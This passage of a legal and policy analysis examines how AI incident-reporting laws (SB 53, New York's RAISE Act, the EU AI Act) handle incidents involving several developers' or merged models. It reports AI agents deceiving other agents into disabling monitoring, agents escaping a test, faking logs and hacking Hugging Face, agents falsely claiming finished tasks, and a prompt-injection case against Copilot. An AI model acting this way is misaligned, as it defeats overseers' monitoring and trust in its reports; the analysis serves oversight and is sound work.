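But the Act does not define "materially", and each company would apply the word to its own chatbot's conversations. The first could say that its chatbot left out the difficult steps, which the group must have learned elsewhere. The second could say that the weapon existed before the group consulted its chatbot. Neither argument is absurd, and if both companies acted on them, neither would report an attack with 80 victims to OES.

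SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk excludes risks from information that is publicly accessible in substantially similar form from "a source other than a foundation model". A developer can rely on this exclusion if the same information is in a textbook, but not if the only other source is a competitor's chatbot.

The Act also prohibits a developer from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from its own models, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith. This discourages a developer from inventing a reason to blame a competitor, but it does little about a judgment that is honest but self-serving and that the developer never has to submit to OES.

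### The exclusion for other software

SB 53 also excludes harm that a frontier model causes "in combination with other software" if the model did not materially contribute to the harm. A model is software, so the exclusion seems to cover a pipeline that joins two developers' models. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), an earlier bill that Governor Newsom vetoed, made this explicit with the phrase "other software, including other models".

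A lawyer could argue that SB 53's drafters dropped those last three words to keep models out of the exclusion. The argument would make little difference, because the main definition requires a material contribution and so already leaves out any model that made none. It still covers a model that contributed materially, whatever software ran beside it.

Another change in the wording is more useful to a regulator. SB 1047 would have excluded a model that did not materially contribute to the other software's *ability* to cause harm, while SB 53 refers to a contribution to the harm itself. A model that picks the targets for a cyberattack carried out by another company's model has plainly contributed to the damage, even though it has not made the other model any better at hacking.

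SB 53 defines "deploy" as making a model available to others for use, modification, copying "or combination with other software". If a customer combines a developer's model with other software, the developer therefore cannot say that the combination was no part of its own deployment.

### A model that deceives someone else

The rule on deception is the only one of the four that requires no injury or loss. It applies when a model uses "deceptive techniques against the frontier developer" to undermine the controls or monitoring of "its frontier developer". The word "its" makes it hard to extend the rule to a model that deceives a customer, a competitor or a competitor's agent. The definition of catastrophic risk supports this narrow reading because it refers to a model that evades the control of its "frontier developer or user", while the deception rule mentions only the developer.

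Suppose an agent running on Anthropic's model deceives an agent running on OpenAI's model into believing that a security check is over, and OpenAI's agent then switches off OpenAI's monitoring of it. As worded, the Act requires neither company to report this unless serious harm follows, because Anthropic's model did not subvert Anthropic's controls, and OpenAI's model subverted OpenAI's controls by mistake, without deceiving anyone. A broad reading of "deceptive techniques" might cover the two models together, but the text offers little support for it.

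Many developers could use another company's model to monitor their agents, and the answer changes if an agent deceives that model. If Anthropic used Google's model in this way and Anthropic's agent deceived it, the agent would have subverted Anthropic's monitoring. Anthropic would have to report the incident if the behaviour also demonstrated materially increased catastrophic risk. Google could reasonably conclude that the incident did not pertain to its model, which only failed to detect the deception, although "pertaining to" is broad enough for OES to disagree.

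The deception rule exempts deception during an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior". This exemption applies only to that rule, and a test of hacking skill is not designed to elicit deception of the developer. The exemption is therefore narrower than the news site Mission Local's description of SB 53's reporting requirements in general as limited to incidents outside an evaluation.

In the best-known case so far, in the summer of 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from an internal cybersecurity test, faked parts of their own activity logs and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at OES, told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to Mission Local. The faked logs look like deception of the developer, so OES may have concluded that they did not demonstrate enough added catastrophic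 risk to require a report. If so, the state's threshold for that risk is high. The Attorney General, the only official who can sue over a missing report, has opened an investigation into the hack.

OpenAI has since asked California to extend the law to models still in training or evaluation, and to conduct that could get past a third party's security and expose that party's confidential information (Constantin, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, 2026). The law would then cover many attacks on other companies even if they caused no injury and the model did not deceive its developer. It would still not cover Anthropic's agent in the example above unless the trick also put confidential information at risk. In November 2026, the state itself recommended expanding incident reporting (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting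 even stronger*, 2026), but its recommendations are not yet law.

### What OES receives, and from whom

A report to OES must contain four items: the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description and whether the incident involved internal use of a model. None of these concerns other developers. The list also omits the name of the model involved, which a signatory of the EU Code must give. A developer that later learns of another company's part "may" file an amended report but does not have to. OES could probably request more information without new legislation, since the Act requires its reporting mechanism to include the four items and does not forbid others. If OES asked whether the developer knows or suspects that another company's model was involved, it would know when to look for a second report.

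OES has few other ways to find out. SB 53 gives it no express power to demand further information from a developer. OES may pass reports to the Legislature, the Governor, the federal government and state agencies, but the Act has no provision for passing them to another developer involved in the incident. The reports are also exempt from public records requests, so the other developer cannot get them that way.

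Members of the public can report critical safety incidents confidentially through the same secure portal as developers, which is linked from Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page. A hospital that had seen two companies' agents at work in its network could name both, as could a downstream provider that had combined the models. But OES "shall" review developers' reports and only "may" review the public's, so it is free to leave unread the report most likely to describe the whole incident.

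### Does New York change the answer?

New York's RAISE Act, whose reporting rules take effect on 1 January 2027, mostly copies California's rule on who must report. According to San Francisco Public Press, an earlier version would have counted events that merely increased the risk of critical harm. The final version uses California's definition instead, according to Sidhu and colleagues. The New York State Senate's *Section 1422* (2026) repeats the duty to report incidents "pertaining to one or more of its frontier models" and the four items a report must include.

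New York's deadline is stricter than California's. A developer must report within 72 hours of determining that an incident has occurred, or of learning enough to reasonably believe that one has. In a shared incident, a credible warning from the other developer could start the 72 hours. Unlike California, New York also requires a developer that follows a federal reporting rule to send the state a copy of its report at the same time. New York's law applies only to frontier models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in the state.

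When both states' laws apply, two developers involved in one incident would each have to file a report with each state, and none of the four reports would have to mention the others. According to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), Illinois has also enacted incident reporting requirements for frontier developers.

The RAISE Act preserves a large developer's right to assert that another person, entity or factor may be responsible for the harm, according to the text from the New York State Senate. This is a defence against liability and does not remove the duty to report. Governor Kathy Hochul's signing memo, quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025), allows a developer to describe the limits of its knowledge when it reports an incident involving a model that an unaffiliated third party has modified. Section 1422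 has no such sentence, but the memo seems to imply that the original developer may still have to report after somebody else has changed its model.

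## Who answers for a model merged from several developers' models?

Under Article 55 of the EU AI Act and SB 53, a person who merges two developers' models probably has no duty to report incidents involving the merged model. Responsibility under both laws depends largely on training compute, and merging uses almost none. The original developers may still have to report, but neither law specifies how a developer's duty to report incidents with its own model applies to a merged one.

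### How merging works

If two models have the same architecture, meaning the same arrangement and size of layers, every weight in one has a counterpart in the other, and a short program can combine the two sets. The simplest method takes a weighted average:

merged weight = α × (weight in model A) + (1 − α) × (weight in model B)

Here α is model A's share, between 0 and 1. Another method, task arithmetic, starts from a base model that both developers have trained further. The program subtracts the base from each version to find what that developer changed, then adds the changes back to the base. Bin Adil and Aamir (2026), in *modelDNA*, give the general formula, which for two models is:

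merged weight = base + λ₁ × (A − base) + λ₂ × (B − base)

Suppose a base model has only two weights, 1.0 and 2.0. One developer tunes it for medical questions, which changes the weights to 1.4 and 2.0. Another tunes the base model for Portuguese and gets 1.0 and 2.6. An equal average of the two tuned models gives 1.2 and 2.3, which keeps half of each change. Task arithmetic with both λs set to 1 gives 1.4 and 2.6, which keeps both changes in full. In a real model with billions of weights, the changes overlap, so the merged model can behave in ways that neither tuned model did.

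Two models trained separately from scratch usually store what they have learned in different places, so averaging them tends to destroy what both learned. Most people therefore merge versions of the same base model. A typical merge involves at least three developers: the one that trained the base model and the two that tuned versions of it.

Averaging two models with 100 billion weights each takes two multiplications and one addition per weight, or about 3 × 10^11 operations, and no training data. Training a systemic-risk model takes more than 10^25 operations. But merging requires access to the weights, so an outsider can merge only models that their developers have released for download or that have been stolen.

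Distillation also passes abilities from one model to another, but it does so by training a "student" model on the outputs of a "teacher". This training takes substantial compute. The student's developer doesn't need the teacher's weights, the student contains none of them, and the two models can have different architectures.

### The EU's one-third rule

Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), somebody who modifies another company's model becomes the provider of the result only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. One indicator of such a change is that the modification used more than a third of the compute that trained the original. If the modifier cannot find out or estimate the original's training compute, the threshold is a third of 10^25 operations for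 a systemic-risk model, or a third of 10^23 for any other general-purpose model.

A company that passes the test with a systemic-risk model takes on the Article 55 duties, including incident reporting. The European Commission's *General FAQ* describes such cases as exceptional. The guidelines are not binding, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them. It has promised to review them as technology and the market change, but its guidelines page lists only the version of 18 July 2025.

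Suppose somebody merges two models that each took 2 × 10^25 operations to train. A third of either model's training compute is about 6.7 × 10^24 operations, and whether the merge exceeds that depends on what counts as compute used for the modification.

| What counts | Amount | More than a third? |
|---|---|---|
| Only the arithmetic of the merge | About 3 × 10^11 | No |
| The second model's whole training as well | 2 × 10^25 | Yes |
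| The arithmetic and the second developer's further training of a shared base | 2 × 10^24, if the base took 1.8 × 10^25 | No |

The guidelines give some support to the second row. Under their annex, a provider that merges weights must count the compute used to train those weights towards the merged model's total. This rule is for deciding whether a model belongs to the systemic-risk class, but the one-third test uses the same annex's definition of training compute.

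The reading in the first row is still the better one. The European Commission justifies the threshold by pointing to the extra data and training that a large modification needs, and a merge needs neither. Under the second reading, a small firm that averaged two downloaded models in an afternoon and offered the result to customers would have to give the AI Office the same risk assessments and incident reports as a leading developer.

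Compute is only an indicator, though, and a poor one for merging. Someone could combine a model that contains detailed information about dangerous viruses with a version of the same base model whose safeguards another developer had removed. The result might be far more dangerous than either, even though merging them took less than a trillion operations. The Commission could reasonably treat the person who merged them as the provider because the systemic risk had changed significantly.

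A test based on behaviour would handle such cases better. *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models* (Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues, 2025), an external study for the Commission's research centre, proposes two ways to measure how much a modification changes a model's behaviour. One scores the original and the modified model on several broad capabilities and adds up the differences. The other gives both models the same questions and measures how often they agree beyond chance. The study treats compute as an easier substitute for these measurements and leaves the threshold to policymakers. Its list of alterations that can change behaviour, which is not meant to be complete, includes fine-tuning and pruning but not merging.

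Pacchiardi and colleagues prefer the broad capability scores because general-purpose models do many things. Comparing individual answers may be more useful for incidents, because a merged medical model could keep nearly the same scores and still recommend the wrong dose of one drug.

### Do the original developers remain responsible in the EU?

The merged model is almost certainly in the systemic-risk class. If the two original models were trained separately, their compute adds up to 4 × 10^25. If they share a base that took 1.8 × 10^25 and each developer added 2 × 10^24, the total is 2.2 × 10^25, counting the base once. Both totals exceed the 10^25 threshold. The model can therefore be in the Act's most closely regulated class even though the person who made it is not its provider.

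The European Commission does not directly address whether the original providers must then report incidents with the merged model. But it makes those who substantially modify a model responsible because the original provider could not reasonably have foreseen how such a modification would change the systemic risk. This implies that the original provider should foresee the effects of smaller modifications and remains responsible for them. A provider can hardly argue that a merge changed its model too little to create a new provider but enough to end its own duty. Under the guidelines, an incident that "indirectly" leads to harm also counts, and releasing a systemic-risk model under an open-source licence does not remove the reporting duty.

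An original developer could argue that its own model never ran and that the fault arose only from the merge. This argument has some merit, especially if the developer's model contributed a small share of the merged model's weights. But if every original developer could use this argument, nobody would have to report incidents involving some of the most capable models in use.

The one-third rule also affects which of the original developers count as providers. In the example with a shared base, the two companies that tuned the base model each used 2 × 10^24 operations, well below a third of the base's 1.8 × 10^25. Neither became a provider of a systemic-risk model, unless its tuning changed the model significantly in some other way. If neither did, the base model's developer is the only company with a duty under Article 55, although it took no part in the tuning or the merge.

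In some cases, nobody has to report incidents with a merged model under Article 55. For example, two separately trained models of 6 × 10^24 operations each fall below the 10^25 threshold, but a merge of them would reach 1.2 × 10^25. If the person who merged them is not a provider, no company has the Article 55 duty. A firm that sells a high-risk system built on the merged model would have to report under Article 73, whatever the compute, but in practice probably only from December 2027.

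Distillation is simpler, because the student's developer trains a new model and is its provider. The guidelines count the compute used to generate the teachers' outputs, unless those outputs are publicly accessible, but not the compute used to train the teachers. A student whose training and data generation together took 5 × 10^24 operations would therefore fall below the threshold, even if it learned from two teachers trained with 2 × 10^25 operations each.

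### Frontier models without a frontier developer in California

If two models were each trained with 2 × 10^25 operations, SB 53 would not cover either of them or a model merged from them. Their combined total is 4 × 10^25 operations, less than half of the law's threshold of 10^26.

SB 53's definition of a frontier model leaves unclear whether the training compute of merged models should be added together. According to the text on CounselStack, the compute of a frontier model includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning or "other material modifications the developer applies to a preceding foundation model". Suppose two companies separately train models with 6 × 10^25 operations each, and a third company merges them. A court might add the two figures to get 1.2 × 10^26 and find that the merged model is a frontier model. It might also refuse to add them, because the law refers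 to "the original training run" in the singular.

Either way, the third company would not be a frontier developer. The definition requires that a person "has used, or intends to use" enough computing power to pass the threshold, and this company used almost none. The two original developers did not pass it either. On a literal reading of California's law, a frontier model could have no frontier developer, so nobody would have to report its incidents.

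The same can happen with ordinary fine-tuning. If one company trains a model with 9 × 10^25 operations and another adds 2 × 10^25, the total passes the threshold but neither company's share does. If the first company had done all the training itself, it would have been a frontier developer.

The harder case is a merge of two models that were each trained with more than 10^26 operations, so both original developers must report incidents with their own models. It is uncertain whether an incident with the merged model "pertains to" those models. Releasing a model for others to modify counts as deploying it, so the developers cannot treat the merge as unrelated to their own actions. But each could argue that the merged model is not one of "its" frontier models, and SB 53 has no rule on when a modified model stops being the original developer's.

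Who must report may depend on the kind of incident. If somebody merges stolen weights and the resulting model injures a person, the developer of those weights must report the theft. Probably nobody has to report a merged model that deceives the person who made it, because the deception rule covers only deception that undermines a frontier developer's controls.

For a catastrophic risk, each developer would ask whether its model materially contributed to the harm. The exclusion in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) for harm "in combination with other software" suits separate programs that run side by side, but nobody can divide an averaged weight into one company's model and another's software. Investigators could run each original model on the inputs that led to the harm. If one gave the same dangerous answer, its developer would find it hard to deny contributing. If neither did, both developers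 could deny it, even though the merged model was made entirely from their weights.

### Can tests identify the parents?

The original developers do not run the merged model and have no logs of its use, and public records of its origins are unreliable. Bin Adil and Aamir report that Hugging Face hosted about 2.9 million model repositories in July 2026, and they cite an earlier finding that over 60% of its models had no documented parent. The site doesn't require or check this information. In *Can a Crow Hatch a Falcon?* (2025), a map of 143 versions of one Qwen model needed a category that included models of unknown origin.

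Someone with access to the weights can often recover the missing information by testing them. In the small example above, the averaged model's weights were 1.2 and 2.3. Subtracting the base leaves 0.2 and 0.3, which is half of the medical change and half of the Portuguese one. Bin Adil and Aamir built a tool, modelDNA, that does this with a sample of the weights and finds the shares that fit best. On one merge with a published recipe, its estimates were within 0.011 of the true shares. On another, in which the shares varied from layer to layer, its estimates had a correlation of 0.999 with the true values.

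Two successes are a small sample, and the method works only if the true parents are among its candidates. It is also less certain if somebody trains the model further after merging. The tool scores an exact merge near 1, a merge with later fine-tuning about 0.4, and a model that is not a merge about 0.25. To avoid false accusations, it reports a merge only at 0.30 or above. It cannot reliably distinguish two parents whose developers changed the base model in nearly the same way.

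Finding a single ancestor is easier. Bin Adil and Aamir compared 15 real models with eight possible bases, and the tool identified all 13 true parent-child pairs with no false positives among the other 107. In *Training Leaves Traces*, Thakur and Khoury (2026) separated descendants from independent and distilled models without error in tests on GPT-2 and a simpler type of network. They also correctly sorted ten public Llama 2 models into three relatives and seven others. In *Who Built This Model?*, Chen, Shang and Liu (2026) could distinguish separately trained models from close relatives across more than 110 pairs. These results matter most in the EU, where the base model's developer may be the only one with a duty to report.

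Tests that use only a model's outputs are weaker. *AttnDiff* (2026) compared several methods on two models: one merged from three others, and one that combined three models through their outputs, much as distillation does. The scores below run from 0 to 1, but each method has its own scale.

| What the method compares | Merged model and its three parents | Output-combined model and its three sources |
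|---|---|---|
| Weights (PCS) | 0.999 for each | 1.00, 0.02 and 0.00 |
| Attention patterns inside the model (AttnDiff) | 0.96 to 1.00 | 1.00, 0.80 and 0.79 |
| Answers to a set of questions (LLMmap) | 0.77 to 0.83 | 0.95, 0.57 and 0.24 |
| Responses to specially designed prompts (ProFlingo) | 0.28 to 0.40 | 0.54, 0.14 and 0.16 |

Even the score of 0.999 does not prove that a model is a parent. Versions of the same base usually score at least 0.99 against each other, so a version that nobody used in the merge could score almost as high. Distillation is harder to trace, as the second model's results show, because the weights reveal only the source its makers built on and the other two look unrelated. *FNF* (2026), which compares patterns of activity inside models, also identified the origins of a model merged from the same three parents, but it too requires access to the model's internals.

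An investigator may have only a transcript of what the merged model wrote. *Every Model Leaves a Trace* (2026) found that identifying a model from its text becomes harder after paraphrasing, and warns that closely related and distilled models are difficult to tell apart. *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (2026) uses the probabilities a model assigns to given answers instead of its weights. But it arranges models in a family tree where each has one parent, so it can't properly represent a merged model. Developers can also make a model easier to identify by training it in advance to give a fixed reply to a secret prompt, one of the techniques *One Sequence Is Enough* (2026) reviews. Averaging the model's weights with another's could weaken that reply.

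The more reliable tests require the merged model's weights, which anyone can download if the firm has released them but an investigator must otherwise obtain from the firm. The AI Office can demand information from providers of general-purpose models and evaluate those models, but it is unclear whether these powers would apply to a firm that the one-third rule does not treat as a provider. If the firm doesn't disclose which models it merged, the original developers may never learn that their models were involved, in which case the EU Code's reporting deadlines would never start for them.

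## How does a developer learn that its model was involved?

Under the EU Code of Practice, a developer's reporting period starts only when it learns that its model was involved in a serious incident. Under SB 53, it starts when the developer discovers the incident. A developer therefore has to find out both that someone was harmed and that its model played a part. When several companies' models are involved, often one company knows about the harm and another knows that its model played a part. Sidhu and colleagues conclude that no single organisation can see every sign of an AI incident.

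### Who holds which records

Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, sort the information that investigators need into three kinds:

- **Activity logs** contain everything that went into and came out of each part of an agent: prompts, web pages, actions, times and reasoning traces (the working that a model writes out before it answers).
- **System documentation and access** cover how the developer trained the model, which version ran and what had recently changed. In serious cases, investigators may also need access to the model itself so that they can re-run the event.
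- **Tool information** covers the browsers, databases and accounts that the agent used, what it did with them and what errors came back.

Public information about an incident is a poor substitute for the system's own records. In 2025, researchers showed that a malicious email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, reveal confidential data. Ezell and colleagues could not tell from the published accounts whether Copilot had failed to distinguish the hidden commands from the user's own, or had recognized them as malicious and followed them anyway. They would have needed the prompts and reasoning traces to find out.

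When a product contains several developers' models, the records are also split between companies. In the earlier example of the doctor's surgery, the first of three models dropped a word when transcribing a call, and a caller with breathing trouble went to the back of the queue. Suppose the caller later needed an ambulance.

| Record | Who holds it | What it contains about the call | What it lacks |
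|---|---|---|---|
| Request log | Each model developer, separately | One input, one output, the time and the customer's account | The other two steps and the harm |
| Orchestration log, kept by the software that passes work between the models | The downstream provider | All three steps in order | The harm |
| Record of effects | The surgery | The time of the call, the ambulance and the diagnosis | Which models handled the call |

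The transcription model's developer may hold both the recording and the faulty text. An engineer who compared them would find the error at once, but nobody has a reason to pick this call out of millions. According to Sidhu and colleagues, companies automatically filter inputs and outputs for harmful or prohibited content, run slower checks on whatever the filters flag, and review their logs from time to time. The filters would not flag a note that a caller is breathing normally.

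The downstream provider can link the three steps if its software saved each intermediate text under the same call number, but it will not look unless the surgery tells it about the ambulance. If the product is a high-risk system, Article 26(5) will eventually require the surgery to do so. Article 73 does not require the downstream provider to then tell the three developers. The developers therefore depend on both the surgery and the downstream provider to pass the news on.

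Automated monitoring misses many incidents even inside one company. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. That share is probably higher for harm in a surgery, where the developer has no monitors.

### When logs are deleted or never existed

Ezell and colleagues report that, as of May 2025, Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years if it detected a breach of its usage policies. Anthropic and OpenAI also offered some customers agreements under which they stored nothing by default.

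A rule like this preserves evidence of misuse much better than evidence of accidents. The surgery's call broke no policy, so the shorter period would apply. If the call was on 1 March and the family complained on 20 April, a developer with a 30-day limit would have deleted the log almost three weeks earlier. Ezell and colleagues recommend that developers keep complete logs for an initial period and extend it when an investigation needs more time. They also recommend keeping logs longer when an agent does riskier work, such as spending a user's money. The extension helps only if somebody alerts the developer before the initial period ends.

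A developer has no request log when a customer downloads its model and runs it on the customer's own hardware. The customer may keep a local log, but the developer cannot access it and may not know that the customer exists. The original developers of a merged model also have no request log.

These gaps also create a bad incentive. The Code's deadline depends on what a developer knows, so a developer that keeps fewer logs will face fewer deadlines. Signatories must still search media reports for incidents, but a newspaper story about the surgery won't help a developer much if it can no longer check whether its model handled the call.

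### What happened when agents interacted

Even a complete message log can give a false picture of what happened. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) set up six agents with their own virtual machines, email accounts and access to Discord, a chat service. Over two weeks, twenty researchers used the agents and tried to make them fail. Four agents ran on Kimi K2.5, a Chinese model that anyone can download, and two on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6.

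In several of the eleven failures the researchers describe, an agent reported that it had finished a task when it had not. One agent said it had deleted a secret from an email account, but the data was still recoverable. A developer that saw only the agent's messages would have concluded that the task was done. The agents' files were no more reliable as evidence, because the agents could edit any file in their workspace, including their memories and instructions.

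An outsider also persuaded an agent to store a link to rules that the outsider could rewrite at any time, and the agent shared the link with a second agent without being asked. If the second agent had followed those rules and caused damage, its developer's log could have contained the rules and the harmful action, but probably not the outsider's conversation with the first agent.

Shapira and colleagues conclude that responsibility becomes harder to trace when one agent's action triggers another's. Even in a case with a single agent, which had disabled its owner's email at a stranger's request, they leave open whether the fault lay with the stranger, the agent, the owner who had set no access controls, the makers of the agent software or the model's developer.

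The study is a set of cases, so it cannot show how often tracing fails. It also did not test how two developers' models affect each other, because the Claude agents and the Kimi agents were on separate Discord servers. But the researchers found responsibility hard to assign even though they had the full conversations from both servers, which is more than any one developer would have after a real incident.

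### Can anyone find the agent at fault?

*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin et al., 2025) tests whether a language model can read the log of a failed task and find the agent that caused the failure. Its benchmark, Who&When, contains 184 logs from teams of agents that gave wrong answers to research questions. An algorithm assembled most of the teams, all of them running on OpenAI's GPT-4o. The other logs come from Magentic-One, a hand-designed team of five agents.

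Three experts spent about 84 hours in total labelling the agent at fault and the step where it went wrong, and each was unsure about 15% to 30% of the labels. They looked for a "decisive error", which the benchmark defines as follows. Let Z = 1 if a run fails and Z = 0 if it succeeds. Agent i's mistake at step t is decisive if

Z(original run) = 1 and Z(run with that mistake corrected) = 0,

where the corrected run keeps everything before step t and adjusts everything after it. If a log contains several decisive errors, the benchmark blames the earliest. Every log therefore has exactly one culprit.

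The best method for naming the right agent succeeded in 53.5% of cases, and the best method for finding the exact step succeeded in 14.2%. Random guesses would have scored about 21% and 12%. The two best methods were different, as GPT-4o named the agent more accurately when it read the whole log at once but found the step more accurately when it read one step at a time. On the longest logs, which had 93 to 130 steps, every method found the right step in nearly 0% of cases.

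The results were better in aggregate, with each of the three methods correctly identifying the agent that caused the most failures across all of Magentic-One's logs. A regulator might therefore learn which component of a widely used product fails most often, even if many of the individual findings are wrong.

Newer methods do much better on single logs. *FALAT* (2026) traces how each step depends on earlier ones, *BLADE* (2026) audits how agents use information, and *Cascade Failure Attribution for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) narrows down the candidate steps before a model judges them. Newer models also help. *CatchBench* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) gave GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5 the 126 logs from Who&When's algorithm-built teams, with long steps cut short. They found the right step in 45% to 50% of these logs, compared with about 13% for GPT-4o when it read each log whole.

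| Method or model | Logs | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best methods of Zhang and colleagues | Who&When, average | 53.5% | 14.2% |
| *FALAT* | Algorithm-built teams | 68.0% | 46.0% |
| *FALAT* | Hand-designed team | 73.0% | 29.1% |
| *Cascade Failure Attribution for Multi-Agent Systems* | Two sets combined | 72.3% | 50.0% |
| *BLADE* | Average of five sets | 66.8% | 57.6% |
| GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5, tested by Zhao and colleagues | Algorithm-built teams | Not reported | 45% to 50% |

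The scores for naming the responsible agent overstate how well the methods diagnose failures. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) found that GPT-4o named the right agent in 59.8% of the hand-designed team's logs but the right step in only 6.9%, so it often blamed the right agent for the wrong reason. A developer that filed a root-cause analysis based on such a diagnosis would probably fix the wrong thing.

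Which model is blamed also depends on the benchmark's rule. Suppose one developer's model invents a fact, and a second developer's fact-checking model lets it through. Under Who&When's rule, the first model would be blamed because its error came earliest. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, use a rule under which the checker would be blamed, because the team of models could still have recovered until the check failed. Both models contributed, and a regulator would want to hear from both developers. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) also treats some failure steps as dependent on the annotator's perspective.

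Missing records make tracing a failure to its cause even harder. Chen and colleagues collected 220 failures with complete records, then tested how well a model could find the cause when some of the information was hidden. With the complete records, the model identified the right agent in 66% of cases and the right step in 30%. When it was given only what the agents had written, and not their inputs or the system's design, it identified the right agent in 54% and the right step in 17%.

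A developer in a shared incident may have full records of its own model and no records of the others. None of these experiments tested that situation.

### When either of two agents would have been enough

A benchmark with only one responsible agent per log cannot represent a harm that has two sufficient causes. Suppose a vaccine depot uses two agents that run on different developers' models, one to save electricity and the other to schedule maintenance. Because of an error in the stock list, both send a command one night to switch off the same freezer. The vaccines are ruined, and either command alone would have been enough to ruin them.

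Under the test in the European Commission's draft guidance, which lawyers call the "but for" test, neither agent caused the loss of the vaccines. The same was true of the two hiring tools in the earlier example. If either agent had not sent its command, the other's command would still have switched off the freezer. The test fails because it removes only one cause at a time, and the vaccines would have survived only if neither agent had sent a command. Who&When's rule corrects later steps as well, so it would attribute the failure only to the agent that sent its command first.

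Du and Chen (2026), in *Audita*, propose a method that looks for the smallest set of actions whose removal would have prevented the harm. In the freezer case, that set contains both commands. Each agent then receives a grade of responsibility:

grade = 1 / (actions in the set + other actions that the test must hold fixed)

Nothing else has to be held fixed here, so each agent's grade is 1/2. If switching off the freezer had required both commands, removing either one would have saved the vaccines, and each agent's grade would be 1. The grades measure how much the outcome depended on each agent, not its share of the blame, and they need not add up to 1.

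Audita also handles redundant commands that had no effect. If the second command reached a freezer that was already off, it did not contribute to the loss. Du and Chen built pairs of incidents with identical message logs that differed only in whether the second command took effect. Any method that uses only the messages must give the same answer for both, so it must be wrong about one. The second agent's developer would have the same difficulty, because only the depot's equipment records could show whether the command took effect.

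Omissions are harder for a developer to notice. Suppose the depot had a third agent whose job was to block unsafe shutdowns, and it did nothing. Its developer could search the logs for harmful outputs and find none. Audita treats the missing command as a possible cause, provided somebody recorded the agent's duty beforehand. When Du and Chen changed only the duties and kept the facts the same, the finding of fault changed in 69.8% of cases.

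In a test with agents that solved maths problems together, Audita's error in assigning responsibility was 0.159, compared with 0.589 for a language model asked to name a culprit. In at least 95% of the failures, two agents were responsible, one that made a mistake and one that should have caught it. In simulated robot accidents where nobody was at fault, the language models named a culprit every time, even though the prompt allowed them to answer "none". Audita made no errors on the simulated accidents, but this is less impressive because Du and Chen defined the right answers using much the same theory of responsibility as Audita's.

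The method also needs far better evidence than developers now have. Every agent must sign its messages and send them through a shared record that nobody can secretly alter. Du and Chen object that ordinary logs do not establish who wrote an entry or whether entries are missing. Investigators must also be able to re-run the models exactly, which they usually can't do with commercial models that run on a developer's servers. On Who&When's ordinary logs, a reduced version of Audita named the right agent in only 40.8% of cases, slightly fewer than the language models it was compared with. Reid and colleagues also warn that agents' messages to one another could become unintelligible to people, so even a complete record might not be readable.

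### Does a developer need to know the exact cause?

Arguably, a developer doesn't need this much precision to report an incident. A signatory of the EU Code must report as soon as it suspects a link to serious harm "with reasonable likelihood", however small its model's part. According to Sidhu and colleagues, developers using the Commission's template initially give only the likely cause, then give the definitive root cause in the final report. In the freezer case, each developer could report that its model had sent a shutdown command and let the AI Office work out how the two commands combined.

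The objection holds for developers that already know of the harm and can find the relevant requests. Even the developer of the surgery's sorting model should report if the model is in the systemic-risk class. The model handled a false summary correctly, but its output put the caller at the back of the queue. The objection is weaker in California, where a developer has to judge whether its model "materially" contributed to a catastrophic risk.

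A low threshold helps a developer much less if it sees only harmless fragments. Suppose criminals shut down a hospital using a script from one company's chatbot that lists the computers on a network, and a polite email from another's that asks staff to install an update. Thousands of honest customers ask for the same things every week, so neither request stands out. If the police give each developer the criminals' account name, the developer can find the conversation, see what the script or email was for, and report.

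If the developers only read in a newspaper that the attackers used AI, each knows just that its model might have been involved. If there are ten plausible developers and two were involved, the average chance for each is 20%, and the Code does not specify whether that is a reasonable likelihood. The AI Office would receive eight mistaken reports along with the two correct ones if all ten developers considered it enough, and no reports if none did.

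The surgery's case would be easier to solve, because the downstream provider knows which three models handled the call. It could send each developer the time and the request number, but neither law requires it to.

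## In three example incidents, do all, one or none of the developers report?

The three incidents below are invented and set in the autumn of 2028, when Article 73 should apply to both sensitive uses and regulated products. In all three, the laws have not changed since December 2026, the products went on sale after the postponed dates, and every developer of a systemic-risk model has signed the EU Code of Practice. Each incident raises five questions: whether the harm is on the law's list, whether the law covers each model, whether each model contributed enough, which developer knows about the incident, and when its time to report begins.

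Although all the harm occurs in Europe, a European blackout can count as a critical safety incident under SB 53, because the law's definition is not limited to events in California. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) notes that New York and Illinois define these incidents identically, so the Californian answers should largely hold in those states too.

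### A blackout caused by two agents

The operator of a regional electricity grid uses an AI agent to balance supply and demand, and an energy trader uses another to buy and sell power from large batteries. The agents run on models from different developers, each trained with more than 10^26 operations. On the evening of 10 November, the grid agent forecasts a shortage and offers a higher price for power. The trading agent predicts that the price will keep rising, so it holds back the batteries' power. This deepens the shortage, and the grid agent raises its offer again. After 40 minutes, the grid agent sends too much power through one substation, and the transformers burn out. Nobody is hurt, but the damage comes to €40 million and replacing the transformers takes two years.

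In the EU, this harm matches two items on the list. The European Commission's draft guidance for Article 73 treats a disruption as irreversible if it disables a substation that takes years to replace. It also treats harm to property as serious if the property can no longer serve its purpose and the damage exceeds 5% of the purchase price. Both models are in the systemic-risk class, so Article 55 covers both developers.

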